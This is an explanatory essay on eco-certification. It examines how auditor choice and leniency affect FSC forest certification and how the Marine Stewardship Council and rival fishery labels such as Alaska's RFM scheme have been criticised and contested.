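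The FSC's rules may account for some of its advantage. It restricted the certification of plantations on land that had been natural forest before 1994, so a company that cleared more forest risked having plantations it could not certify. But CERTFOR's final standard contained much the same central ban, with no measurable effect. CERTFOR's auditors may have applied the ban less firmly, or its companies may have been less willing to change.

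## Auditors competing under one forest standard

Lax auditing may explain why CERTFOR's ban on clearing natural forest had no measurable effect in Chile. Auditing can be lax even without a rival scheme, because forest managers in the FSC choose their own auditor and get the same label whichever one they choose.

### Choosing and paying an auditor

The FSC licenses both commercial and non-profit auditing firms and mostly lets them set their own fees. In *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, Isman (2024) surveyed certified forest managers and found a median fee of about $7,400 a year. Managers can change auditors every year, but they must first correct any major violations their current auditor has reported.

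Those reports can be expensive for the client. If an auditor finds five or more major violations in one audit, it must suspend the certificate. If it finds fewer, the client has three months to correct them and must then pass an extra audit. Some corrections are cheap, such as buying protective clothing for loggers, but a limit on harvesting can cost more than $100,000. An auditor that reports fewer violations therefore saves the client money. Auditors also have some choice over which FSC criteria they check on a visit.

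An auditor can be lenient without meaning to be. Cook (2021) observed people at work in the FSC system and argues, in *The role of auditing at the nexus between global certification standards*, that auditors' own values shape their audits. Simon Counsell, who helped establish the FSC and now runs a website critical of it, puts more weight on money. He told Vardar and Ünker (2023), in *Deforestation Inc*, that "the weaker the certifiers are, the better for the client".

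### How the FSC supervises its auditors

Since 2005 the FSC has left accreditation to a separate company, Assurance Services International (ASI). ASI assesses every auditing firm at least once a year by reading its documents, visiting its offices and checking some of its work in the forest. In a witnessed audit, an ASI assessor watches the auditor at work. ASI may also visit a forest after the auditor has left and compare its findings with the auditor's report. A complaint can lead to further checks, which FSC's *Response to recent media report by ICIJ* (2023) says may be unannounced.

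ASI's main sanction is to suspend an auditor's licence, either worldwide or in particular regions. The auditor's clients then have six months to find another auditor or lose their certificates. In 2011 ASI suspended one large firm, which never regained the right to certify in Brazil. It suspended another worldwide for a few months in 2016–2017. According to FSC (2026), ASI suspended a third in December 2024 after finding evidence of "ghost audits", presumably meaning audits that were documented but never carried out.

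Other rules are meant to limit personal ties between auditors and clients. The same person cannot both advise and audit a company, and can normally audit a client only three times in a row. But the client can stay with the same audit firm, so the firm still has a reason to keep the client happy.

The suspensions show that Counsell exaggerates in claiming that the FSC has never overseen its auditors, but it is hard to tell how well the oversight works. The FSC reports that ASI has found fewer major failings among auditors over the past decade and takes this as a sign of improvement. But over the same period, ASI began to choose its checks according to risk. Without knowing how many checks ASI made and where, an outsider cannot tell whether auditors improved or ASI looked in different places.

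ASI is not fully independent of the FSC, which is its only shareholder and reviews its performance every year. However, the FSC handed control of the business to ASI's supervisory board in 2017. In a theoretical chapter of the thesis, Isman concludes from a model that accreditors should not be profit-maximising companies. He also finds that accreditation does good only if it is compulsory for auditors, as it is in the FSC, or if buyers are sophisticated enough to take it into account.

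### Fined companies with valid certificates

In March 2023 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published a nine-month investigation, conducted with 39 media partners, into environmental auditing. The reporters found that more than 340 certified forest-products companies had been accused of environmental crimes or other wrongdoing since 1998. About 50 of them held certificates when a government agency fined or convicted them. The figures cover several certification schemes, including the FSC and PEFC.

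One example was Mil Madeiras Preciosas, a timber company that manages more than half a million hectares of Amazon rainforest. Its website said it had been "certified with flying colours". Brazilian authorities had fined it 37 times since 1998 by ICIJ's count (36 by Vardar and Ünker's), for violations including stockpiling and transporting wood without legal documents.

The FSC told the reporters that it was unaware of the penalties against Brazilian companies and that its standards might not cover every environmental issue. In its later statement, it added that nobody had presented it with the environment agency's investigations, which "may or may not be relevant" to its rules. Neither article includes a reply from the company's auditor. Auditing firms that spoke to ICIJ admitted that auditors sometimes miss problems or fraud, but said this happens in only a small percentage of cases. Linda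 Brown, co-founder of the auditing firm SCS Global Services, accused critics of using "the exception to prove the rule".

The fines alone do not prove that an auditor was lenient, because some may have concerned matters outside the FSC's rules. But illegal transport of timber is relevant to a scheme that requires companies to obey the law. The FSC's answer is also troubling, because it shows that a government could penalise a certified company repeatedly without the FSC finding out.

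A later Brazilian case, about which both the auditor and the FSC answered questions, shows how this can happen. After finding evidence of fraud, a federal agency in May 2023 banned all operations by Samise, which logs a concession in a national forest in Pará. Eleven days later, Samise moved 3,800 cubic metres of logs to a sawmill, according to Earthsight's *Watch your step! The Dutch decking built with suspect Amazon timber*. Its FSC certificate remained valid throughout the 39-day ban. In 2025, a court convicted Samise in one of two criminal cases, although the company denies tampering with the tags that identify its logs.

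Imaflora's *Company Response* (2026) says that Samise never told the auditor about the ban. Imaflora learned of the trouble in August 2023, when Brazil's forest service imposed a separate suspension, and it suspended the certificate that week. It also denied ignoring its audit team's advice to suspend Samise again in January 2024, saying that it suspended the company on 1 February.

FSC's *Company Response* (2026) said that decisions about certificates belonged to the auditor, and acknowledged that FSC's rules do not specifically require companies to tell their auditor about a government suspension. Imaflora seems to have acted promptly once it knew, so the delay in 2023 is better evidence of a gap in the rules than of a lenient auditor. Still, Imaflora says it monitors official decisions about its clients, and it missed this one for about two months. Imaflora cancelled the certificate in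 March 2026. That June, FSC (2026) said it had asked ASI to investigate a recent report, probably Earthsight's, that raised concerns about auditors' diligence.

### Measuring how strict each auditor is

Cases like these cannot show how common leniency is, because reporters look for failures. Isman took a more systematic approach, using the audit reports that the FSC publishes. The data cover forests that held an FSC certificate for at least one year between 2015 and 2019. The regions studied have about a third of all FSC certificates and include most of the Americas, large parts of Asia, and some of Africa and Europe. Isman counted the major violations in 3,810 audits, a quarter of which reported at least one, and collected 387 fee quotes through the survey.

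Counting violations is not enough to identify the lenient auditors. If badly run forests seek out a lenient auditor, it may end up reporting more violations than a strict auditor with well-run clients. Isman therefore treats the expected number of reported violations as the product of two things:

expected reports = auditor's relative rigour × forest's baseline violations

The baseline is the number the largest auditor would be expected to report in the same forest under standard conditions. Isman predicts it from characteristics such as the forest's size and how long it has been certified, and from conditions in its country. Isman also corrects statistically for unobserved differences between forests that choose different auditors.

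In a hypothetical forest where the largest auditor would report four violations, the strictest of the seven main auditors would report about six and the most lenient about two, a little over a third as many. The manager would lose the certificate for six violations. The ranking is more believable because the only two auditors that ASI suspended from forest certification between 2011 and 2020 are both among the three most lenient, and because campaign groups such as Earthsight have reported that the most lenient auditor missed serious violations, including illegal logging. But differences between forests explain much more of the variation in violation reports than differences between auditors do.

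Auditors also reported 121% more violations in audits that ASI inspected than in similar audits it did not. They may work harder when someone is watching. ASI also sends its inspectors where it expects trouble, which may explain some of the difference. The study adjusts for many signs of trouble, but ASI may know things that are not in the data.

### What managers will pay for leniency

Isman then models certification as a yearly sequence of three steps. Auditors set their fees, forest managers decide whether to be certified and by whom, and auditors inspect the forests and report violations that managers must correct. Managers know roughly how strict each auditor is and consider the cost of corrections when they choose.

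An auditor's likely strictness varies across regions and years, mainly because ASI inspects it more often in some than in others. Isman uses this variation to estimate how much managers dislike strictness. ASI tends to inspect popular auditors more often, which could make managers seem to like strictness. Isman corrects for this with variation in how many similarly experienced rivals each auditor faces.

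Managers would pay about $4,100 more, over 40% of the average fee, for an auditor one standard deviation more lenient than its competitors. They would pay almost as much to avoid changing auditors, and only 3% of certified forests switched in a given year. Most managers therefore have little reason to shop around once certified. Leniency matters more when they first choose an auditor, or when ASI suspends the one they have.

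### How much strictness a voluntary scheme can bear

Stricter auditing makes managers of certified forests correct more violations, but it also drives some of them out of the scheme, after which FSC auditors can no longer require corrections. Isman uses the model to estimate which effect is larger.

One simulation raises every auditor below a minimum level of rigour to that minimum. Doubling today's minimum makes only another 4% of the forests leave. The total number of violations that auditors report, and managers presumably correct, peaks at 12% above its current level, when the minimum is 160% higher than today's. If the minimum rises by more than about 250%, so many forests leave that the total falls below its current level.

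The FSC cannot simply order an auditor to be stricter, so Isman also simulates suspensions. The table compares suspending the most lenient auditors with hypothetically keeping them in business but making them as strict as the next most lenient auditor.

| Auditors targeted | Suspended: certified forests | Suspended: violations reported | Made stricter: certified forests | Made stricter: violations reported |
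|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most lenient | −5.9% | +2.5% | −1.2% | +0.7% |
| Two most lenient | −12.9% | +3.7% | −5.9% | +3.3% |
| Three most lenient | −15.1% | +4.9% | −10.7% | +7.9% |

Suspending the most lenient auditor drives more forests out of certification than making it slightly stricter would, because managers have to go to the trouble of finding a new auditor. But suspension still improves the total more, since some managers who stay choose a firm much stricter than the next most lenient one, perhaps because it has a local office.

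The gains are modest and depend on several assumptions. The model takes each forest's violations as given, so managers do not behave better in anticipation of a strict audit. It also assumes that suspending one auditor does not make the others stricter, and that a forest that leaves the scheme loses all the benefits of certification, although some managers would keep improvements they had already made. These three assumptions probably make enforcement look less useful than it is. On the other hand, the study counts a missing helmet and an unsustainable harvest equally if both are major violations. Isman had also not yet adjusted all the margins of error for the use of estimated inputs, so the exact percentages warrant some caution.

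Isman estimates the net benefit of suspending the most lenient auditor at about $23 million a year. I would not rely on this figure, because it depends on what shoppers in surveys said they would pay for certified products.

 

A real change in the FSC's rules points to the same trade-off. In 2014 the FSC began to require certified companies to keep at least 80% of any large, undisturbed forest landscapes in their natural state. In another chapter of the thesis, Isman and co-authors found that after the change, Russian concessions containing such landscapes became less likely than other concessions to join the FSC or stay in it. They also found some signs that the rule helped conserve these landscapes in forests that stayed certified.

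### Random auditors in Gujarat

Under stricter supervision, the client still chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested the effect of changing this as well. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

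The two-year experiment involved 473 plants, and the researchers randomly chose about half for a new auditing system. Under this system, the regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

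Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The new system also led plants to cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

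The experiment assigned plants to the new system at random, so differences between the plants are unlikely to explain these results. But it introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A scheme that adopted only central payment might get most of the benefit or much less.

The law required these audits, so the experiment also cannot show whether plants would have left a voluntary system. Companies leaving is the main risk for the FSC, which is voluntary. Back-checking may also be more difficult in forestry. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but it is harder to check whether a logging company properly consulted an Indigenous community.

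ASI's visits after an audit already resemble back-checks, but FSC clients still choose and pay their auditors. Counsell wants the FSC to allocate auditors itself. In a reply to a television documentary, FSC (2024) noted the difficulties in high-risk regions and said that assigning auditors or making companies rotate them could be considered in some contexts. Isman suspects that the FSC hesitates because a new system might cost forest managers more than certification is worth to them. The thesis does not estimate what would happen if a central fund paid the auditors.

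## The Marine Stewardship Council and its critics

Fishing companies also choose and pay the auditors who assess them for the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), the best-known label for wild-caught fish. WWF and the consumer-goods company Unilever founded the MSC on the model of the FSC. Marine scientists and conservation groups have accused the MSC of being too lenient. Critics of the SFI could point to a stricter rival, but the MSC is itself the leading scheme in its market.

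### A council without members

In 1992 the cod fishery on Canada's Grand Banks collapsed. According to the MSC, 35,000 fishers and plant workers lost their jobs. In an article published by MSC (2018), WWF recalls deciding, soon after the FSC's launch, that seafood buyers' influence was one of the most effective ways to improve fishing. Unilever, then a leading fish processor, wanted healthy stocks to buy from and was also under pressure from Greenpeace. According to *The Marine Stewardship Council*, a scholarly history, Greenpeace was campaigning against industrial fishing for sandeels, which North Sea seals and seabirds eat, and had asked Unilever and other companies to stop selling products containing fish oil.

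WWF and Unilever announced their plan in early 1996 and launched the MSC in 1997. It became independent of them in 1999.

ICSF, a group that supports fishworkers, reported in its article *Focus* that the 1996 plan called the MSC a "membership body". The founders hired the consulting firm Coopers & Lybrand to design the organisation, and ICSF reported that the firm's staff studied the FSC to learn from its mistakes and successes. Synnott recalls that the consultants advised against having members, which probably explains why the MSC has nothing like the FSC's voting chambers.

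A board of trustees governs the MSC, alongside a technical advisory board and a stakeholder council. The MSC told World Fishing that each must include people from a range of sectors. But the MSC has no fixed voting shares, so some groups can be left out. In 2010, *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (Jacquet, Pauly and colleagues) pointed out that none of the MSC's 13 board members came from the developing world, compared with five of the FSC's nine.

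Companies that use the MSC's label pay an annual fee and a royalty, which starts at 0.5% of the wholesale value of the labelled products they sell. These payments rose from 7% of the MSC's budget in 2006 to 49% in 2011, according to *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013). Charitable donations still supplied most of the budget in 2008–09. By 2019, label payments brought in £21 million of the MSC's £26 million income, according to *Small is beautiful, but large is certified* (Le Manach, Jacquet and colleagues, 2020).

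The MSC emphasises that it receives no money for assessments or certifications, but it earns royalties on labelled fish from certified fisheries. *Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood* (Froese and Proelss, 2012) points out that refusing or withdrawing a certificate therefore costs the MSC income.

Large buyers added to the pressure on the MSC to grow. In 2006 Walmart promised that it would soon buy wild-caught fish only from MSC-certified fisheries. The label covered six fisheries in 2004 and 94 by 2010. *Record Number of Fisheries Engaged in MSC Global Program* (Ohlemeier, 2026) reports 789 fisheries in the programme in August 2026. The MSC's *A Decade of Change* (2026) puts the programme's share of the world's wild catch at 20%.

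### How a fishery earns the label

The applicant defines the fishery it wants to certify, so two fleets that catch the same fish with different gear can apply separately. It then hires an auditor supervised by ASI, the FSC-owned company that also supervises forest auditors. The auditor may begin with a confidential pre-assessment and tell the applicant whether it is likely to pass. The MSC has estimated that a full assessment costs between $15,000 and $120,000.

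In a full assessment, the auditor scores the fishery out of 100 on each of 28 indicators (formerly 31), grouped under three principles: the health of the stock, the effect of fishing on the rest of the ecosystem, and the quality of management. A fishery fails if any indicator scores below 60 or if its average under any principle is below 80, the score the MSC regards as global best practice.

A fishery can pass with some scores between 60 and 80, but the auditor attaches a condition to each, requiring the fishery to reach 80 within five years. For example, if a principle has ten equally weighted indicators, a fishery that scores 70 on six and 95 on four averages 80 and passes with six conditions.

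At least two independent scientists review the auditor's draft, and the public can comment on it. Anyone who has taken part in the assessment then has 15 working days to object to the final draft. An objector may have to pay a fee, which the MSC capped at £15,000 until 2010 and then at £5,000, with exemptions for groups that cannot afford it. The MSC appoints an independent adjudicator, usually a lawyer, who first decides whether the objection has a reasonable chance of success. If so, the adjudicator encourages the two sides to negotiate, and holds a hearing if they fail to agree.

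The adjudicator reviews the auditor's decision rather than rescoring the fishery. An objector can win by showing that the auditor broke the procedure, got an important fact wrong or ignored important information. If the dispute is only about the auditor's judgment, the objector must show that "no reasonable certification body could have reached such a decision". Even when an objector wins, the adjudicator sends the matter back to the auditor, who makes the final decision.

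A successful fishery has an audit every year and a new full assessment every five years.

### Two swordfish fleets

In Atlantic Canada, one fleet catches swordfish with harpoons and another uses longlines, which carry many baited hooks. Harpooners choose each fish and catch nothing else by accident. The auditor gave the harpoon fleet a perfect score on the ecosystem principle, with no conditions, and nobody objected.

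The longline fleet caught about 20,000 swordfish a year. It also hooked about 100,000 sharks, 1,200 loggerhead turtles and 170 leatherback turtles, according to Christian and colleagues. Nobody knew exactly how many of these animals survived. The fleet barely passed the ecosystem principle and received six conditions. Six of its indicators must therefore have scored between 60 and 80, while higher scores on others kept the average above the pass mark.

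Four conservation groups objected to the certification in September 2011, complaining that observers covered only 5% of the fishing, that there was no limit on the blue shark catch, and that the fleet did not use proven ways of avoiding turtles. The certification stood. Christian and colleagues explain that the MSC's rules asked whether a fishery avoided "serious or irreversible harm" to threatened species. When several fisheries kill the same animals and nobody knows how many each kills, the auditor has a lot of room to decide that one fleet's share is acceptable.

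Both fleets can now use the same label. The harpooners had applied for it partly to show customers that their fish was better. Southern Fried Science, a marine science blog, reports that expensive American shops promoted harpooned swordfish more heavily after its certification. The longliners' certificate took away much of that advantage.

The MSC's general defence is that it wants fisheries to raise their scores from 60 to 80, and it can only require this of fisheries it has certified. A label for harpooners alone would not have influenced how longliners treated turtles. The value of this approach depends on whether fisheries improve after certification. A 2011 study for the MSC by the consultancy MRAG found that 9% of fisheries rose from below 80 to 80 or more on an indicator of stock health, and another 9% fell below 80. MRAG attributed the falls to changes in the scoring method. It also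 found that the greatest potential for improvement came before certification, when fisheries were trying to qualify. The MSC calls this study independent, but MRAG was also one of its auditors.

### Are certified stocks overfished?

Jacquet and five other scientists published their criticisms of the MSC in the journal *Nature* in 2010. Two of them, Daniel Pauly and Sidney Holt, had advised the MSC in its early days. Their article was an opinion piece about particular fisheries and did not attempt a representative sample. The weight of spawning pollock in the eastern Bering Sea, where the MSC had certified its largest fishery, fell by 64% between 2004 and 2009. The MSC certified Pacific hake in 2009, although the population had fallen 89% from its 1980s peak.

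In a reply reproduced by Saving Seafood, the MSC said that pollock numbers rise and fall naturally and were still close to the target. It also pointed out that the hake figure used the highest population ever recorded as its baseline. That objection is fair because almost any stock looks depleted compared with its record high.

The MSC's other, weaker defence of the hake fishery was that managers reduced catches to cautious levels when forecasts showed a decline. The managers' own rule was to keep the stock at 40% of its unfished size, reduce catches if it fell below that, and close the fishery at 10%. The stock was already below 40% in 2007. Yet in 2008 managers set the highest catch limits ever, and Canadian government scientists took the unusual step of writing a minority report against them.

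A new stock assessment in 2009 supported the Canadians' warning. Objectors argued that the auditor should have considered the assessment, but the adjudicator ruled that the auditor did not have to, because it came out after the certification process began. By 2012 the hake stock did not seem close to collapse but was still below its target.

Froese and Proelss studied certified stocks more systematically. They listed the stocks that MSC fisheries were catching in April 2011 and looked up the best estimates of each stock's size and the fishing pressure on it. They compared both with the levels that would produce the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a stock can supply indefinitely. To allow for uncertainty, they ignored differences of less than 10%.

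Froese and Proelss could not judge 11% of the stocks for lack of information. Of the rest, 31% were both too small and too heavily fished. In a fifth of the stocks with official management plans, managers were aiming for too high a rate of fishing. Froese and Proelss also read more than 100 assessments and related documents, and "could not help the feeling" that auditors bent the rules for their clients. This was an impression. Unlike Isman in forestry, they did not measure auditors' leniency.

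MSC called the finding about overfished stocks false, and the chair of its technical advisory board called the results irrelevant. In *Rebuttal to Froese and Proelss "Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood"* (Agnew, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2013), MSC staff and advisers objected to the definition of "overfished" and to some of the estimates of how large stocks should be.

A hypothetical stock helps explain the dispute over the definition. It would weigh 1,000,000 tonnes if nobody fished it, and it gives its maximum sustainable yield when it weighs 400,000 tonnes.

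| Size of the stock | Froese and Proelss | MSC |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 tonnes or more | Not overfished | Not overfished |
| 200,000 to 400,000 tonnes | Overfished | "Depleted" but not overfished |
| Below 200,000 tonnes | Overfished, with too few adults to breed normally | Overfished |

The MSC accepts stocks in the middle row if the fishery has an effective plan to rebuild them. Its definition follows the guidelines of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Froese and Proelss acknowledged this, but argued that international treaties oblige countries to keep stocks at the higher level. They also said that no legally binding definition exists. The MSC was therefore entitled to its definition, though shoppers might be surprised to learn that fish with a sustainability label came from a "depleted" stock.

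Part of the problem remains whichever definition of "overfished" is used. Agnew and colleagues analysed 45 certified stocks and found none that were overfished in the MSC's sense. But Froese and Proelss (2012) noted in *Is a stock overfished if it is depleted by overfishing?* that 12 of the 45 were below their most productive size and seven were being fished too heavily. Both sides agree on what it means to fish too heavily. The MSC allows such fishing for a time if there is evidence that the stock will stay at its most productive size or recover to it.

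That hope was too optimistic for North Sea saithe, a relative of cod. The fishery was certified in 2008, and fishing was too heavy that year and the next. By 2012 the stock had fallen to less than half its most productive size. *Assessment of MSC-certified fish stocks in the Northeast Atlantic* (Opitz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) suggests that saithe was not a rare exception. It found that 11 stocks, about half of those with data, were fished too heavily in their first certified year.

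Even so, Froese and Proelss advised people to keep buying certified fish. Of the certified stocks they could judge, including those certified by a rival scheme called Friend of the Sea, between 47% and 69% were healthy and moderately fished, compared with an estimated 15% of all stocks. *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers* compares 45 certified stocks with 179 others and reports a smaller gap, with 74% of certified stocks above their most productive size, compared with 44% of the others.

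Shoppers can therefore learn something useful about a stock from the label, but certification may not have caused the difference. Fisheries that do badly in the confidential pre-assessment can drop out without the public finding out. Froese and Proelss had suitable data on only 12 stocks that were too small when they were certified. Six grew afterwards, two changed little and four shrank by more than 10%. Froese and Proelss suggested a different label for fish from stocks that are still rebuilding.

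### What objections achieve

Christian and colleagues collected all 19 formal objections that groups had made to MSC certifications by the end of 2012. Only one objection prevented a certification. The 17 fisheries that got the label despite objections were 12% of certified fisheries but supplied 35% of the certified catch, so the disputes tended to involve large fisheries.

The successful objection came from Marine Scotland, a government body, and concerned mackerel from the Faroe Islands. The Faroes had left international talks on sharing the stock and set their own catch limits. Conservation groups had never won outright. In one objection, they pointed out that courts had repeatedly found Alaska's pollock fishery in breach of national law. The MSC later explained that "Respect for laws is different to compliance with laws", and that its standard did not require perfect compliance.

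Christian and colleagues concluded that the MSC's principles were too lenient and gave auditors too much discretion. Several of them worked for groups that had filed objections, including Oceana and the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, so they were judging disputes their own side had lost. The low success rate of objections also does not show whether objectors were right about the fisheries, because the adjudicator rules on whether the auditor's decision was reasonable, and a reasonable decision can still be mistaken.

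The MSC told WholeFoods Magazine that it was a mistake to treat objections as something to win or lose, because most of the fisheries concerned had made changes. The MSC has since counted objections in 46 completed assessments. Two fisheries failed to get certificates as a result, but four out of five objections led to some change in the assessment. For example, the North Sea brown shrimp fishery agreed before a hearing to do more to protect habitats and to test ways of releasing unwanted catch alive.

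These changes are a benefit that a count of victories misses. But the MSC's figure does not show how much the changes helped, because it counts a revised action plan the same as a refused certificate. Conservation groups also need money and scientific expertise to object. The Danish Society for Nature Conservation withdrew its objection to a mussel fishery because of the cost.

### Large boats and pictures of small ones

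Jacquet and colleagues also accused the MSC of shifting towards large industrial fisheries. Le Manach, Jacquet and colleagues later compared the fisheries the MSC had certified with 399 photographs from its reports and Facebook page. They counted a boat as small if it was under 12 metres long and did not tow its gear. "Passive" gear, such as pots and hooks, stays in place and the fish come to it.

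| | Share of photographs | Share of certified fisheries | Share of certified catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small boats | 49% | 20% | 7% |
| Passive gear | 64% | 40% | 17% |

In late 2000, small boats caught almost 70% of MSC-certified fish, but the label then covered very few fisheries. Small boats' share has averaged about 8% since 2009.

The MSC complained to the journal that some of the researchers had not declared their ties to BLOOM, a campaign group that had criticised the MSC. In Le Manach, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), *Correction*, the journal added those ties to the declared interests and warned that the results could not show why the MSC chose its pictures. A member of the editorial board had no concerns about the study's design. Le Manach and colleagues had noted that the pictures matched the text beside them, which often discussed the need to certify more small fisheries.

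The figures support the claim that the MSC mostly certifies industrial fishing while advertising a different kind. They do not show that the fishing it certifies is bad, since large boats can fish healthy stocks and passive gear can also do harm, as the longlines that caught the Canadian turtles did.

Jacquet and colleagues wanted the MSC to exclude certain kinds of fishing, including the most damaging bottom trawling and any fishery that supplies fishmeal for farm animals. The MSC answered that it judges fisheries by their effects at sea and does not ban particular gear or uses of the catch. It has kept to this position on krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat. Jacquet and colleagues criticised the certification of an Antarctic krill fishery in 2010, partly because much of the catch became animal feed. The fishery won recertification in November 2026, according to *Antarctic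 Krill Fishery Behind Aker BioMarine's Krill Ingredients Recertified by the MSC* (Ohlemeier, 2026).

### A stricter standard, postponed

In 2022 the MSC launched Version 3 of its standard, with stronger rules on lost fishing gear and on shark finning, the practice of cutting off a shark's fins and throwing away the body. Version 3 also required auditors to use a set method for evaluating evidence. That method could have answered part of the complaint about auditors' discretion, but some of the new requirements proved hard to apply.

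In January 2024 the MSC gave new applicants until February 2026, and certified fisheries until November 2030, to move from the older Version 2.01 of its standard. Make Stewardship Count, a coalition of more than 90 conservation groups and experts, said it was "incredibly disappointed", according to SeaChoice's *New MSC standard delayed*. Kate O'Connell of the Animal Welfare Institute feared that the MSC was "caving to industry pressure", according to SeafoodSource's *Marine Stewardship Council fisheries head Jay Lugar clarifies revision process*.

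In mid-2024, the MSC published technical amendments that it said would reduce cost and complexity without changing the performance it expected of fisheries. But MSC (2025) reported that testing and feedback had revealed further practical problems, and it widened the revision to cover endangered species and fisheries under international management. It also proposed changing the thresholds for monitoring catches on the high seas to make them practical for different types of fishery.

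In October 2026 the MSC opened a consultation on the full set of changes, with a deadline of 8 December. The MSC's *Fisheries Program Revisions* gives September 2027 as the expected publication date for Version 4, which would take effect in early 2028. A fishery that renews its certificate under Version 2.01 in 2027 could therefore keep the older rules until about 2032, a decade after the MSC launched the stricter ones.

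Rules that auditors cannot apply consistently give them more discretion, which is what the critics complain about, so the delay does not prove that the MSC gave in to the industry. But the MSC has let fisheries stay under the older rules while it fixes the new ones, and it has a commercial reason to be patient. Fisheries that find its standard too expensive can switch to another label, and the MSC would lose the royalties on their fish.

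## Rival fishery labels and the benchmark that recognised them

Alaska's salmon fishery had held an MSC certificate since 2000. In January 2012, its largest processors, which handled 75% of the harvest, said they would stop paying for certification when the certificate expired that October, according to *Alaska salmon processors pull back from MSC*. They switched to a label they already had from the state's seafood marketing agency.

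### Why the processors left

James Browning of the Alaska Fisheries Development Foundation, which held the fishery's MSC certificate, said at the time that most of the companies wanted to put their resources into "a broader marketing message", according to SeafoodSource's *Alaska salmon processors back out on MSC*. Michael Cerne, who ran the Alaska Seafood Marketing Institute, said in Anchorage Daily News' *Facing tough market, salmon processors plan return to certification program* (2015) that shops were promoting the fish as MSC fish instead of Alaskan fish, and that the MSC had intruded into how Alaska governed its fisheries. The MSC had also collected millions of dollars in fees from processors, which in Cerne's view helped to fund their competitors.

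The fees that annoyed processors were probably the royalties, because the audits cost little once many companies share them. The Alaska Fisheries Development Foundation's *MSC Alaska Salmon Client Group* (2026) says that in 2025–26 members of the group that holds the certificate paid $444 per million pounds of salmon they had bought. A 0.5% royalty on a million pounds of labelled fish, at a hypothetical wholesale price of $4 a pound, would be $20,000. The charges in 2012 may have been different, but World Fishing also says the processors left largely for financial reasons.

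The MSC's rules also irritated Alaska's salmon industry. In 2007 the auditor had listed some 70 issues for the fishery to resolve, and 19 remained in December 2011. Most of these concerned the effects of hatchery fish on other salmon, according to The Fish Site's *Alaska salmon industry pulls out of MSC programme*. During the fishery's 2013 reassessment, the auditors delayed certifying Prince William Sound until they could examine a state study of its hatcheries. The draft reassessment report prompted Copper River Seafoods, a processor that had stayed with the MSC, to announce that it would leave in 2014. The company told Fishermen's News that it could not support a scheme that "failed to certify all fisheries" in a state it considered a global model (*Copper River Seafoods Withdrawing Support of MSC*, 2013).

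### A label from a marketing agency

The Alaska Seafood Marketing Institute is a public corporation funded partly by a tax on processors. The state's governor appoints its board from the seafood industry. In 2010 the institute created the Responsible Fisheries Management (RFM) certification scheme, the same year that Alaska's fish and game department gave up its role as the MSC's client for salmon. In March 2011, Alaska salmon became the first fishery to get the new certificate, according to Perishable News' *Wild Alaska Salmon Earns New Responsible Fisheries Certification* (2011).

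The institute hired an outside auditor, Global Trust, which was also accredited to carry out MSC assessments. So the processors' complaint was about the MSC's rules rather than who did the auditing. The institute based its own rules on two documents from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the 1995 code of conduct for fisheries and the guidelines for labelling fish.

RFM had the same weakness as the SFI in the 1990s, because the institute that marketed Alaskan seafood also owned the standard for judging Alaskan fisheries. The institute later separated the standard's owner from the clients applying for certificates, and set up a committee on the standard that included environmental groups. In July 2020 it handed RFM to a separate non-profit, the Certified Seafood Collaborative, according to Perishable News' *Alaska Salmon Fishery Recertified to RFM Standard*. The Alaska Fisheries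 Development Foundation says the institute made its early reforms partly to win greater acceptance in the market, which was also why the American timber association gave up control of the SFI.

### Walmart and the federal government

Walmart's policy was to buy fish with an MSC certificate or an equivalent, but the company had not said what counted as equivalent. According to Saving Seafood, Alaskan suppliers heard in June 2013 that Walmart would stop buying their salmon unless it had the MSC's label. The Environmental Law Institute's *Major Retailer Lauded for Demanding Credible Fishery Certification* (2013) congratulated Walmart and agreed that RFM was not consistent with the MSC. Alaskans protested, some with posters that read "Don't let outsiders tell us what to eat".

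By September Walmart was looking for a way to accept more than one standard. In *Testimony of Jeffrey Rice* (2013), its senior director of sustainability told a Senate subcommittee that there "can and should be multiple standards" and that Walmart's staff were certainly not experts on managing fisheries. Walmart had therefore asked The Sustainability Consortium, a university-led body whose members include retailers and their suppliers, to write principles for judging schemes. Walmart adopted these principles and accepted RFM in 2014, as Towers reports in *Wal-Mart Accepts Alaska's Sustainable Salmon Certification*.

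Federal buyers went further and dropped private certification altogether. Guidelines from 2011 for cafeterias and shops in federal buildings had named the MSC and a list of recommended seafood from the Monterey Bay Aquarium. In *The Role of Certification in Rewarding Sustainable Fishing* (2013), Darren Blue of the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, called these "helpful examples for vendors, not eliminating factors". But Saving Seafood quotes an instruction in the old guidelines to "only offer" fish that had one or the other, which reads more like a requirement.

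Alaska senator Lisa Murkowski campaigned against the guidelines and introduced a bill to stop federal agencies using private schemes to judge domestic fish. The administration removed the references to these schemes in September 2013. Blue testified that fisheries under US management did not need an outside certificate to show they were responsible. The revised guidelines pointed vendors to FishWatch, a website run by the federal fisheries agency, so federal buyers were now relying on the government's own account of fisheries it manages.

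Both changes helped RFM. Walmart decided that RFM was good enough after applying a list of principles, while the federal government made no judgment about it. Both changes came after heavy political pressure, so neither is good evidence that RFM was as strict as the MSC.

### Back to the MSC

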